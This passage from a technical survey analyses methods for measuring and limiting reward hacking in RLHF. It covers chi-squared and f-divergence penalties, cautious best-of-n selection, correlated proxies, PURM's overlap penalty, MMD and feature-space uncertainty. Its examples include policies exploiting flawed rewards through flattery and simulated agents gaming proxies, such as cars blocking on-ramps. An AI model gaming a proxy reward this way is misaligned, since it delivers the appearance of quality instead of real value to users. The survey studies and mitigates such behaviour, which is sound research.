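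The bound depends on the coverage of a single good policy, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy that training could reach. A policy that always gives an answer that the reference policy gives half the time has a coverage coefficient of 2. If the reference policy gives that answer once in a million attempts, the coefficient is a million, and the theorem requires 500,000 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

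The proof compares a policy's reward error with its penalty. Let ε be the typical error in the fitted reward differences on reference responses. Ignoring constants, a policy with coverage coefficient C can have an average error of up to ε√C, but its penalty is βC. The error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(4β), however large C becomes. A large β therefore limits exploitation, but it also increases the good policy's penalty, βC(π*).

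The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the labelled responses came from the reference policy and that the candidate policies include the regularised optimum. The best β depends on the coverage of π*, which developers do not know. The factor e^(2R) also grows quickly, from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this exponential factor by also training on ratings of how much better the chosen response is, if the ratings are accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences do not follow from a single reward, no algorithm can have a guarantee based only on the coverage of one good policy.

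An example with two very rare answers illustrates the difference from DPO. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, and the reference policy gives a safe answer with a reward of 0.5 half the time and each rare answer once in 2,000 attempts. One rare answer has a true reward of 1, and every other answer has a true reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward model may give the high score to the wrong one. If it does, then at β = 0.032 the KL optimum gives the wrong answer 99.99% of the time and the mixed optimum gives it 0.8% of the time. With the best β for this example, the KL optimum still gives the safe answer 94% of the time, but the paper's appendix has a harder construction in which DPO does badly at every β.

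The experiments are small. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
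| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between DPO and the chi-squared method is not statistically significant. The gaps are large when DPO has a weak penalty or trains for longer, partly because the same β means a stronger penalty in the chi-squared method, whose policies also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL. The results show that the chi-squared method is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

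### Other f-divergences

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study a wider family of penalties for training that collects new preference labels every round. For every penalty that meets their conditions, one of their algorithms has a total shortfall that grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The choice of penalty changes a constant in that bound.

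The constant depends on how sensitive the policy is to its scores. If a response's score rises by a small multiple of β, its log-probability rises by that multiple times a sensitivity, holding the normalising constant fixed. The sensitivities are

- 1 for KL(π ‖ π₀);
- 1/(1 + 2w) for KL(π ‖ π₀) plus chi-squared;
- w for KL(π₀ ‖ π).

For a response that is already 100 times as likely as before, the sensitivity is 1 for KL(π ‖ π₀), about 0.005 for the mixed penalty and 100 for KL(π₀ ‖ π). Adding chi-squared therefore reduces the effect of a reward error to about 1/200 of what it is under KL(π ‖ π₀) alone. Using KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead makes the effect 100 times as large, which fits the earlier finding that this divergence barely responds to a new exploit. The constant in the bound is the largest sensitivity over all responses and reward functions in the class, so it is below 1 for the mixed penalty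 and at least 1 for KL(π₀ ‖ π).

Wu and colleagues measure each policy's shortfall from the best policy under its own penalty, so changing the penalty also changes the target, and a smaller constant does not mean that the policy will have a higher true reward. They also assume that the set of candidate reward models includes the true reward, which rules out errors that more labels cannot fix. Their experiments are simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward in 25 dimensions, and include no language model. In these simulations, the mixed penalty gave a smaller shortfall than KL.

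### Selecting responses more cautiously

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how strongly it optimises. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a selection rule that approximates the chi-squared optimum without training the policy:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which (r̂ − λ)/β, with negative values set to 0, averages 1 over these responses.
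3. Go through n draws in turn and accept each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the largest possible reward and negative values again count as 0. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if none passes.

In the three-response example with β = 0.05, λ is about 0.4. The rule always accepts the exploit, accepts a good answer one time in six and never accepts a weak one. It stops after about 12 draws on average, and it returns the exploit about 12 times in a million even if n is very large. Best-of-n becomes more likely to return the exploit as n grows.

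Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems every selection method falls short of a good policy by at least ¼ · ε√C, where ε is the reward model's root mean squared error on reference responses and C is the good policy's coverage coefficient. With a well-chosen β, their rule matches this bound up to a constant factor. Best-of-n's shortfall can grow with ε√n, and on some problems it is roughly ε^(2/3) even with the best n. For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01, or ten times ε.

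They tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from these. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-8,192 first and the chi-squared rule second:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
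|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The chi-squared rule did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve cases and lost by less than one point in the other four. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, and the clearest is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the chi-squared rule, because the researchers used the best β for it but a fixed n for best-of-n. They suspect the gaps are small because answers are either right or wrong, and under their theory best-of-n with a suitable n is already close to optimal in that case.

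If no scores tie, best-of-8,192 has the same chi-squared divergence from the reference policy with all four reward models, but its effect on GSM8K accuracy ranged from −5.6% to 13.1%.

Soft best-of-n, which randomises the choice in a simpler way, can also help. Aminian and colleagues identify conditions under which it has a smaller upper bound on lost true reward than ordinary best-of-n when the proxy is inaccurate.

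### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward function a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. This is stricter than positive exploitability. In the four-response table at the start of the report, best-of-16 against the model that overrates D has positive exploitability but still raises true reward, so only a larger n, such as 100, counts as reward hacking.

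Their bound comes from splitting the proxy into two parts. After rescaling both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By Cauchy-Schwarz, optimisation can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from true reward:

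true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

If the right-hand side is positive, true reward has improved. The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), so the penalty should be stronger when the correlation r is lower.

Applying the bound to best-of-16 with the two reward models from the four-response table gives:

| Reward model | Correlation r | Suggested λ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
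|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates D | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Swaps B and C | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.047 | 0.258 |

Both guarantees are valid, but they rank the reward models in the wrong order. The formula's suggested penalty is also less than half as large for the model that further optimisation can exploit. Correlation is an average over reference responses, and D is too rare among them to lower it much. If a tester's sample misses D, the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the suggested penalty is zero.

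The divergence in this bound compares the policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions they visit. The usual alternative compares the actions that each policy chooses in the same state, which can miss small changes that accumulate. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of entering a harmful state at each step and cannot leave it. Raising this chance to 1% changes few individual choices, but over 100 steps it raises the probability of ending up there from 10% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action distributions cannot, in general, give a guarantee like theirs. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

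A policy's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish states visited by the two policies and used its output to estimate the density ratio. They tested five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was low total commuting time. Without a penalty, autonomous cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moved faster.
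- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a diabetes simulator, the proxy favoured spending less on insulin over patient health.
- In the language model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every tomato plant appear watered.

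The table shows median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
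| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulator, whether the penalty compared actions or visited states mattered more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on visited states gave a large one. Chi-squared clearly outperformed KL in the grid world, but KL had the higher median in the traffic and pandemic simulators when the penalty considered states without actions.

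For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The larger reward model used for evaluation is also imperfect. The researchers did not train a policy on it directly because they found that strong optimisation could exploit it too.

### Helpful penalties and unusual responses

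All of these experiments test whether a penalty leads to a better policy, which is weaker evidence than showing that chi-squared predicts exploitability. A penalty can help just by keeping the policy near a decent starting point, even if the divergence is the same for an exploit and an excellent new answer. *Correlated Proxies* also chose the best penalty strength using true reward, which a developer would not normally have. Testing prediction would require comparing the divergence with reward error across many policies and reward models, which none of these papers does.

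A penalty that treats all unusual behaviour alike can be useless at any strength. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looks in four grid worlds for a penalty strength that ranks a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking policy trained on the flawed reward. In many cases, no such strength exists. Suppose the policy trained on the true reward gains 2 points of proxy reward at a divergence of 4, while the hacking policy gains 10 at a divergence of 6. The penalty must be below 0.5 per unit of divergence for the good policy to beat the starting policy, but above 4 for it to beat the hacking policy.

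The quality of the reference policy matters for the same reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying near a poor reference policy limits how good the trained policy can become, while a weaker penalty lets it exploit the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" and favours correcting the proxy reward. It also cites reasoning models that were trained successfully without a KL penalty, where moving far from the initial model was not a problem in itself.

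Some methods make the penalty more selective. *GARDO* (2025), which trains diffusion models to generate images, uses a gated penalty and updates the reference model during training so that the reference doesn't limit later improvement. Caution, a response-level alternative, selects which scores to lower using the reward model's internal features.

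## Overlap between distributions of reward scores

A penalty on policy divergence lowers the reward for every unusual response, whatever the reward model has learned about it. If the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, a penalty can instead depend on how much each response's distribution overlaps with the others. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a penalty. PURM did well in its main training run, but the penalty's formula can increase the advantage of an exploit.

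### Two outputs for each response

A standard reward model ends in a single output, the score. PURM has two output heads, which are small final layers reading the same network's features. One gives the mean μ of a normal distribution over the response's score, and the other gives its standard deviation s. The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

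P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

Training minimises the negative log of this probability for the annotators' choices. If both deviations are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Larger deviations move the probability towards one half. A difference of 3 between the means gives a 95% preference when both deviations are zero, 91% when both are 1 and 74% when both are 3.

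The labels constrain the deviations only loosely, because a larger difference between the means can offset a larger spread. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 95% of the time. All three rows below fit that rate equally well, and the last column gives the Bhattacharyya coefficient between the two score distributions:

| Standard deviation of each score | Difference between means | Overlap |
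|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.45 |

Comparisons among many responses show which scores are more variable than others, but they only weakly constrain the overall scale. If the sigmoid were a cumulative normal curve, which it closely resembles, one could multiply all the means by any factor above 1 and increase the variances to match without changing any predicted preference, but the overlap would change. The overlap therefore depends on both the preferences and the scale that training happens to produce.

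It is unclear which kind of uncertainty PURM's second head learns. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) treats the variance of a predicted reward distribution as a signal of aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the human data. For epistemic uncertainty, it points to Bayesian reward models, which learn a distribution over the network's weights. PURM's loss involves only responses in the training data, so on a response unlike any of them, the predicted deviation is an extrapolation, just as the predicted mean is.

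### From overlap to a penalty

PURM measures overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which for two normal distributions has a simple formula:

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The exponential shrinks as the means move apart. The square root is 1 when the deviations are equal and falls as they become more different. Sun and colleagues average a response's coefficients with other responses to get its uncertainty u. In PPO, they replace the score with

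penalised score = μ − 10 · u

Since u lies between 0 and 1, the penalty is at most 10 points. It is highest for responses whose scores are hard to tell apart from the rest.

This is uncertainty about an ordering, which differs from uncertainty about a score. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which concerns choosing among options by repeated trials, gives the same coefficient for normal distributions and interprets a value of 1 as maximum uncertainty about which of two options is better. By the Bayes-error bounds described earlier, a low coefficient means that a classifier could usually tell which of two responses a score belongs to. When a reward model is confidently wrong about an exploit, it scores the exploit far above the other responses, so the overlap is low and the ordering looks certain.

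The coefficient can be misleading even as a measure of ordering. If two responses' scores have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 10, the responses are equally likely to have the higher score, yet the coefficient is only 0.44.

### Noisy labels and unfamiliar data

Sun and colleagues tested PURM's uncertainty measure with noisy preference labels and with data unlike its training set. They present the results as evidence that it responds to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

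The noise test is a weaker check of the second head than it may appear, because label noise raises the overlap even if the predicted deviations never change. If annotators agree on a pair 95% of the time and both deviations are fixed at 1, the fitted means are about 3.8 apart and the overlap is 0.17. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowers the observed agreement to 77%. The fitted means are then 1.6 apart, and the overlap rises to 0.72. An ordinary reward model with a fixed deviation attached to every score would show the same rise.

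Noise is also a poor stand-in for exploitation, because perfectly consistent labels can lead a reward model to overrate responses too.

Unfamiliar data is a closer test of exploitability, but a test set from another source is not selected for high scores. An optimiser maximising μ − 10u selects responses with a high mean and a low reported overlap, so it will favour cases where the extrapolation fails. A measure can be higher on average on unfamiliar data and still be low on the few responses that optimisation finds.

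### The training run

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses. The table gives each method's best result. The worst-case ensemble scores every response with several reward models and uses the lowest score.

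| Reward model | Step of highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 896 | 50.3% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM's win rate peaked 320 steps later than the standard model's and 5.6 points higher. It peaked only 64 steps later than the ensemble's but 4.4 points higher, and PURM needs one reward model while the ensemble needs several. A higher peak is better evidence than a later one that the penalty changed what the policy learned, because a penalty can delay overoptimisation just by slowing training.

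Sun and colleagues give no error bars and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, which they say would have cost too much. With 1,000 judged responses per method, sampling error alone would give the difference between two win rates a standard error of about 2.2 points, and variation between PPO runs would add to that. Choosing the best step for each method also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The lead over the ensemble is therefore promising but uncertain. The judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

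Sun and colleagues also compared the overlap with a simpler penalty, the predicted standard deviation, and favour the overlap. One argument for the overlap is that it has a fixed range and does not change if every mean and standard deviation doubles, whereas the simpler penalty would double. An advantage of the simpler penalty is that it never rewards a response merely for having a score far from the others.

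### An outlier under the formula

PURM's formula shows how this reward arises. Suppose a typical response's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty uses the overlap with this distribution. An ordinary answer's score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An exploit deserves no higher score than the typical response, but its score has a mean of 5.

If the exploit's deviation is also 1, the overlaps are 0.969 for the ordinary answer and 0.044 for the exploit. The penalty lowers the ordinary answer's score by 9.7 points and the exploit's by 0.4, so the exploit's lead grows from 4.5 points to about 13.75.

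One might expect the penalty to work as intended if the reward model reported a high deviation for the exploit. The next table keeps the exploit's mean at 5 and changes only its deviation:

| Deviation of the exploit's score | Overlap | Penalised score | Lead over the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.488 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.311 | 1.9 | 11.1 |

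Raising the deviation to about 5 reduces the lead, but never below 9.3, which is twice what it was without any penalty, so no reported deviation makes the penalty protective here. Above a deviation of about 5, the overlap drops again, because the coefficient also falls when the distributions differ in width, even if their centres are close. The ordinary answer is nearly identical to the typical response, so its overlap is close to the maximum.

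Unlike PURM's penalty, a penalty based on variance does not make an outlier with an ordinary variance look better. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, one principled pessimistic score is the mean minus s²/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1 and deviations of 3 for the exploit and 1 for the ordinary answer, the exploit's lead would shrink from 4.5 points to 0.5. With equal deviations, it would stay at 4.5. The paper cautions that the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, so this penalty also depends on the reward model assigning high variance to uncertain scores.

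The same effect occurs at the bottom of the scale, because the coefficient ignores which of two means is higher. A terrible response with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1 also has an overlap of 0.044, so its penalised score is −5.4, compared with −9.2 for the ordinary answer. Under these assumptions, PPO would favour the terrible response.

The four-response table at the start of the report gives a less extreme case. It scores A, the correct and clear answer, at 0.9 and D, the false one, at 1.0. If every score has a deviation of 0.2 and overlap is averaged over draws from the reference policy, A's average overlap is 0.75 and D's is 0.66, so D, the exploit, gets the smaller penalty. Raising D's deviation alone never brings its average above 0.74. If the other deviations are 0.1, a high deviation for D can lift its average slightly above A's, to 0.55 against 0.52. Here, too, the reported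 uncertainty has little effect on which answer gets the larger penalty.

### When the penalty can help

These examples are consistent with the training run, because the result depends on which responses a score is compared with. The penalty can reduce an exploit's lead over another high-scoring answer. If the typical response still has a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, a good answer with a mean of 3 and a deviation of 1 has an overlap of 0.325 with it. An exploit with a mean of 5 and a deviation of 3 has an overlap of 0.415, so the penalty cuts its lead over the good answer from 2 points to 1.1. An exploit with a mean of 4 and a deviation of 5 would fall behind the good answer. Here, protection does depend on the reward model reporting a high deviation for the exploit.

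The penalty may also work by discouraging the policy's most common responses. Suppose that the comparison responses come from the policy in training, which now writes the exploit 90% of the time. The exploit has a mean reward of 5, honest answers have a mean of 0, and all standard deviations are 1. Exploit responses are then compared mostly with other exploit responses, so their average overlap is 0.90, while the average for honest answers is 0.14. The penalised scores are −4.0 for the exploit and −1.4 for the honest answer, so the honest answer now ranks higher.

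In this example, the order reverses once the exploit makes up more than about 76% of responses. Below 50%, the penalty increases the exploit's advantage. Such a penalty would not stop an optimiser from discovering an exploit, but it could stop the exploit from taking over completely. It would also discourage an excellent answer once that answer became common. This mechanism could account for a later and higher peak even if the overlap did not identify any reward errors. A win-rate curve cannot distinguish the two explanations. That would require recording μ, s and u for individual responses during training and comparing them with the actual errors.

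If the scores all lie close together relative to their deviations, neither effect matters much. Every overlap is then near 1, and subtracting almost the same amount from every score barely changes which responses PPO favours.

Reward scores may also not follow a normal distribution. Suppose half of annotators would score a response near 3 and the other half near −3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A single normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and its overlap with a typical response at 0 is 0.76. The true two-peaked distribution has an overlap of only 0.43, because few of its scores are near 0. A mixture model, such as PRISM (2026), can represent more than one peak, so it would give a more accurate overlap here, but it would also penalize a response that divides annotators less heavily.

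### Comparing proxy scores with gold scores

PURM compares the scores of different responses under one reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares the scores that two reward models, the proxy and the gold model, give to one policy's responses. It does this in two steps:

1. Shift and rescale the scores of each reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1. Two models that differ only by a constant and a positive factor then count as identical, which is reasonable because they would rank policies in the same order.
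2. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of scores, using a squared exponential kernel. This kernel gives a similarity of 1 to equal scores and close to 0 to distant ones.

The experiment repeated the RLHF process four times. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against it. The main proxies had 70 million parameters. Every 300 steps of PPO, the researchers scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions with the gold model and the proxy. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

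The gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round when each new proxy was trained on all the labels so far and each policy restarted from the same initial model. In every round, MMD fell early in training and then rose again at high KL. The rise was fastest in the first round, when the proxy had the least data. In that round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative, but they stayed positive in later rounds.

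MMD has some value beyond KL, because at similar KL it rose faster for the reward model that also led to the worse collapse. But a low MMD does not seem to identify the reward model that is best to optimise. In the same experiments, training each proxy on only the latest round's labels produced a consistently low MMD in the final round, but combining the labels from all rounds led to higher gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

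### Matching distributions with opposite rankings

The reason is partly in the formula. It compares every proxy score with every gold score, without recording which two scores belong to the same response. It therefore compares marginal distributions, meaning how often each score occurs under each model. Three equally common responses show what this can miss:

| Response | Gold score | Proxy score | Reward error |
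|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Both reward models give the scores −1, 0 and 1 equally often, so the distributions are identical and the MMD between them is zero, with or without standardising the scores. But the proxy ranks every pair in the wrong order, so best-of-n with a large n almost always returns C, the worst response, and the average reward error rises from 0 to nearly 2.

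Conversely, the MMD can be positive even when the proxy and gold models rank all responses identically. If the proxy score were the cube of the gold score, for example, best-of-n would make the same choices with either model, but the MMD would be positive on most sets of responses.

Standardisation can also hide errors. If optimisation raises every proxy score by 5 and leaves the gold scores unchanged, exploitability is 5. When the means come from the optimised policy's own responses, standardisation subtracts the whole increase and MMD stays at zero. Using means and variances fixed before optimisation would preserve the increase.

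MMD can detect extreme outliers among the highest rewards, but it could miss a modest exploit that still scores high enough for best-of-n to select. Suppose that gold scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy agrees with them except on 1% of responses, to which it gives a score of 3. With a kernel of width 1, the standardised MMD is about 0.016, less than the typical sampling error of around 0.02 for 2,000 responses. If the proxy gives those responses a score of 100 instead, MMD rises to about 0.39. Most of that increase comes from the standardisation, because the extreme scores raise the variance so much that the other 99% of scores end up close together near zero.

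The measure also requires gold scores for the optimised policy's responses. In the experiment, producing them took about 18 hours for each run of four rounds, in addition to roughly 35 hours of training. Outside a simulation, a developer would need human ratings or another trusted judge. If those ratings were on the same scale as the proxy reward, the developer could subtract them from the proxy reward on each response and average the differences to get the average reward error. The individual differences would also show where the errors are.

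## Distance in the reward model's feature space

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called features, before scoring it. Two responses can have the same score but very different features, so features can reveal an unfamiliar response that score overlap would miss. Methods based on features need no gold scores, and they measure each response's distance from familiar ones.

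### Features and text probabilities

The features usually come from the last layer of the language model inside the reward model. A set of weights θ̂ then turns them into a score:

r̂(x, y) = θ̂ · z(x, y)

Here z is the list of features, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* explains why uncertainty should show up at this layer. (This 2024 paper, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, is separate from the heavy-tail work of Zhang, Li and colleagues.) Pretraining on large amounts of text gives the model features that work for many kinds of writing, but the final weights depend on the preference data. If the labelled pairs rarely differ in some feature, its weight is little better than a guess.

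Rewording a sentence can greatly change its density ratio, but its feature distance barely changes if the reward model represents both versions similarly. Developers can also compute feature distance from the labelled texts alone, without knowing how likely their writers were to produce them. Unlike best-of-n divergences, feature distance can differ between two reward models at the same n.

### The linear bound

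Suppose the true reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, with unknown weights θ. The reward error on a response is then Δ · z, where Δ = θ̂ − θ. For each training comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and add up the products of these differences:

H = sum over comparisons of dᵢdᵢ′

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so H is a square matrix. It records how often, and by how much, the labelled pairs differed in each direction. The quantity Δ′HΔ equals the sum of (Δ · dᵢ)², which is the total squared error in the reward differences on the training pairs. Its square root is the parameter error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

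|Δ′z| = |(H^½ Δ)′(H^−½ z)| ≤ √(Δ′HΔ) · √(z′H⁻¹z)

The reward error is therefore at most the parameter error times the feature distance, √(z′H⁻¹z). This distance is large when z points in a direction where the training pairs rarely differed. If they never differed in some direction, H has no inverse, so developers add a small constant to its diagonal.

Preference labels cannot reveal a constant added to every score, so it makes sense to measure features from their average v under the reference policy. Replacing z with z − v gives a limit on how far a response's error exceeds the reference average. For a single prompt, averaging over the optimised policy's responses gives a limit on exploitability:

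X(π) ≤ √(Δ′HΔ) · √((z̄ − v)′H⁻¹(z̄ − v))

where z̄ is the optimised policy's average feature list. Like the chi-squared bound, this multiplies an error on the training data by a measure of how far the policy has moved. But chi-squared allows for any pattern of errors and is infinite if the policy writes something the training distribution never produces. The linear bound covers only the errors that wrong final weights can cause, so it can be small even for a text that nobody has written before.

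### A well-covered and a poorly covered direction

A reward model might have two features, completeness and flattery, measured relative to the average reference response. Each unit of completeness adds 1 point of true reward, and flattery adds none. The responses differ by one unit of completeness in 1,000 training pairs and by one unit of flattery in another 10. H then has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

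Annotators choose the more complete response in 735 of the 1,000 pairs. They also happen to choose the more flattering one in 7 of the 10 pairs. Guessing would produce 7 or more such choices 17% of the time. The fitted weights are log(735/265) = 1.02 for completeness and log(7/3) = 0.85 for flattery, and the parameter error is 2.75.

| Response | Completeness, flattery | Proxy reward | True reward | Reward error | Feature distance | Limit on error |
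|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very complete | 3, 0 | 3.06 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Complete, slightly flattering | 1, 1 | 1.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Pure flattery | 0, 4 | 3.39 | 0 | 3.39 | 1.26 | 3.48 |
| Curt | 0, −4 | −3.39 | 0 | −3.39 | 1.26 | 3.48 |

Without a penalty, an optimiser picks pure flattery. Subtracting the limit on the error lowers pure flattery's score to −0.09, while the very complete answer still scores 2.80, so the ranking is correct. The distance ignores the sign of the error, so the curt response has the same distance as pure flattery even though the reward model underrates it.

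Collecting 990 more comparisons that vary flattery would cut the distance for pure flattery from 1.26 to 0.13 but would not change the policy's divergence from the reference policy.

A direction can be poorly covered even when every feature varies often. Suppose the longer response is more complete in 1,000 pairs and less complete in only 10. Both features vary in all 1,010 pairs. But a response one unit longer and one unit more complete than average has a distance of 0.03, while one that is one unit longer and one unit less complete has a distance of 0.32. Their straight-line distances from the average would be the same.

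### What the features leave out

Suppose accuracy also matters, but neither feature reflects it. Two answers are equally complete, but one contains a false claim that lowers its true reward from 3 to 1. Both have the features (3, 0), a proxy reward of 3.06 and a distance of 0.09. The error on the false answer is 2.06, about eight times the bound of 0.26. The bound fails because the true reward is no longer a weighted sum of the features.

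More data of the same kind makes this worse. Ten times as many comparisons would reduce the distance to 0.03 but leave the error at about 2, so the false answer would look even safer. If annotators share a bias, extra comparisons similarly make the biased weight more certain, so the distance becomes too small to signal the error.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the bound for neural networks. With high probability, the reward error is at most b · √(z′M⁻¹z) plus a constant, where b depends on the data and on the required confidence. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the method drops the constant. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, and then each new response needs only a small calculation.

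Their matrix M sums zz′ over individual responses instead of over differences within pairs, which can overstate coverage. If both responses in each of 1,000 pairs contain four units of flattery, M gives pure flattery a distance of about 0.02, as if it were thoroughly covered. But the responses in each pair don't differ in flattery, so the pairs contain no information about what flattery is worth, and H's entry for it is zero.

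To test the measure, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong. They ran PPO without a KL penalty on dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. Every ten steps they recorded the uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The correlations between the two were:

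| Source of uncertainty | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Features of one 7-billion-parameter reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

These figures appear to compare averages at successive points in a training run, not individual responses. Anything that rises steadily during training, including KL or the step count, could therefore correlate strongly with a growing gap. Even so, not every uncertainty measure does, as the negative figure in the last row shows. A Gaussian process, a statistical model also fitted to the features, did less well on summaries. Its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold rewards were still close. The correlations are good evidence that feature distance can signal when a run is going wrong,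 but they do not show which responses are responsible.

In another experiment with human preference data, subtracting each response's uncertainty from its score worked better than ordinary PPO. GPT-4 and human annotators preferred the resulting summaries in 50% of comparisons and the PPO summaries in 30%. For dialogue, the lead was smaller, at 33.5% to 27%.

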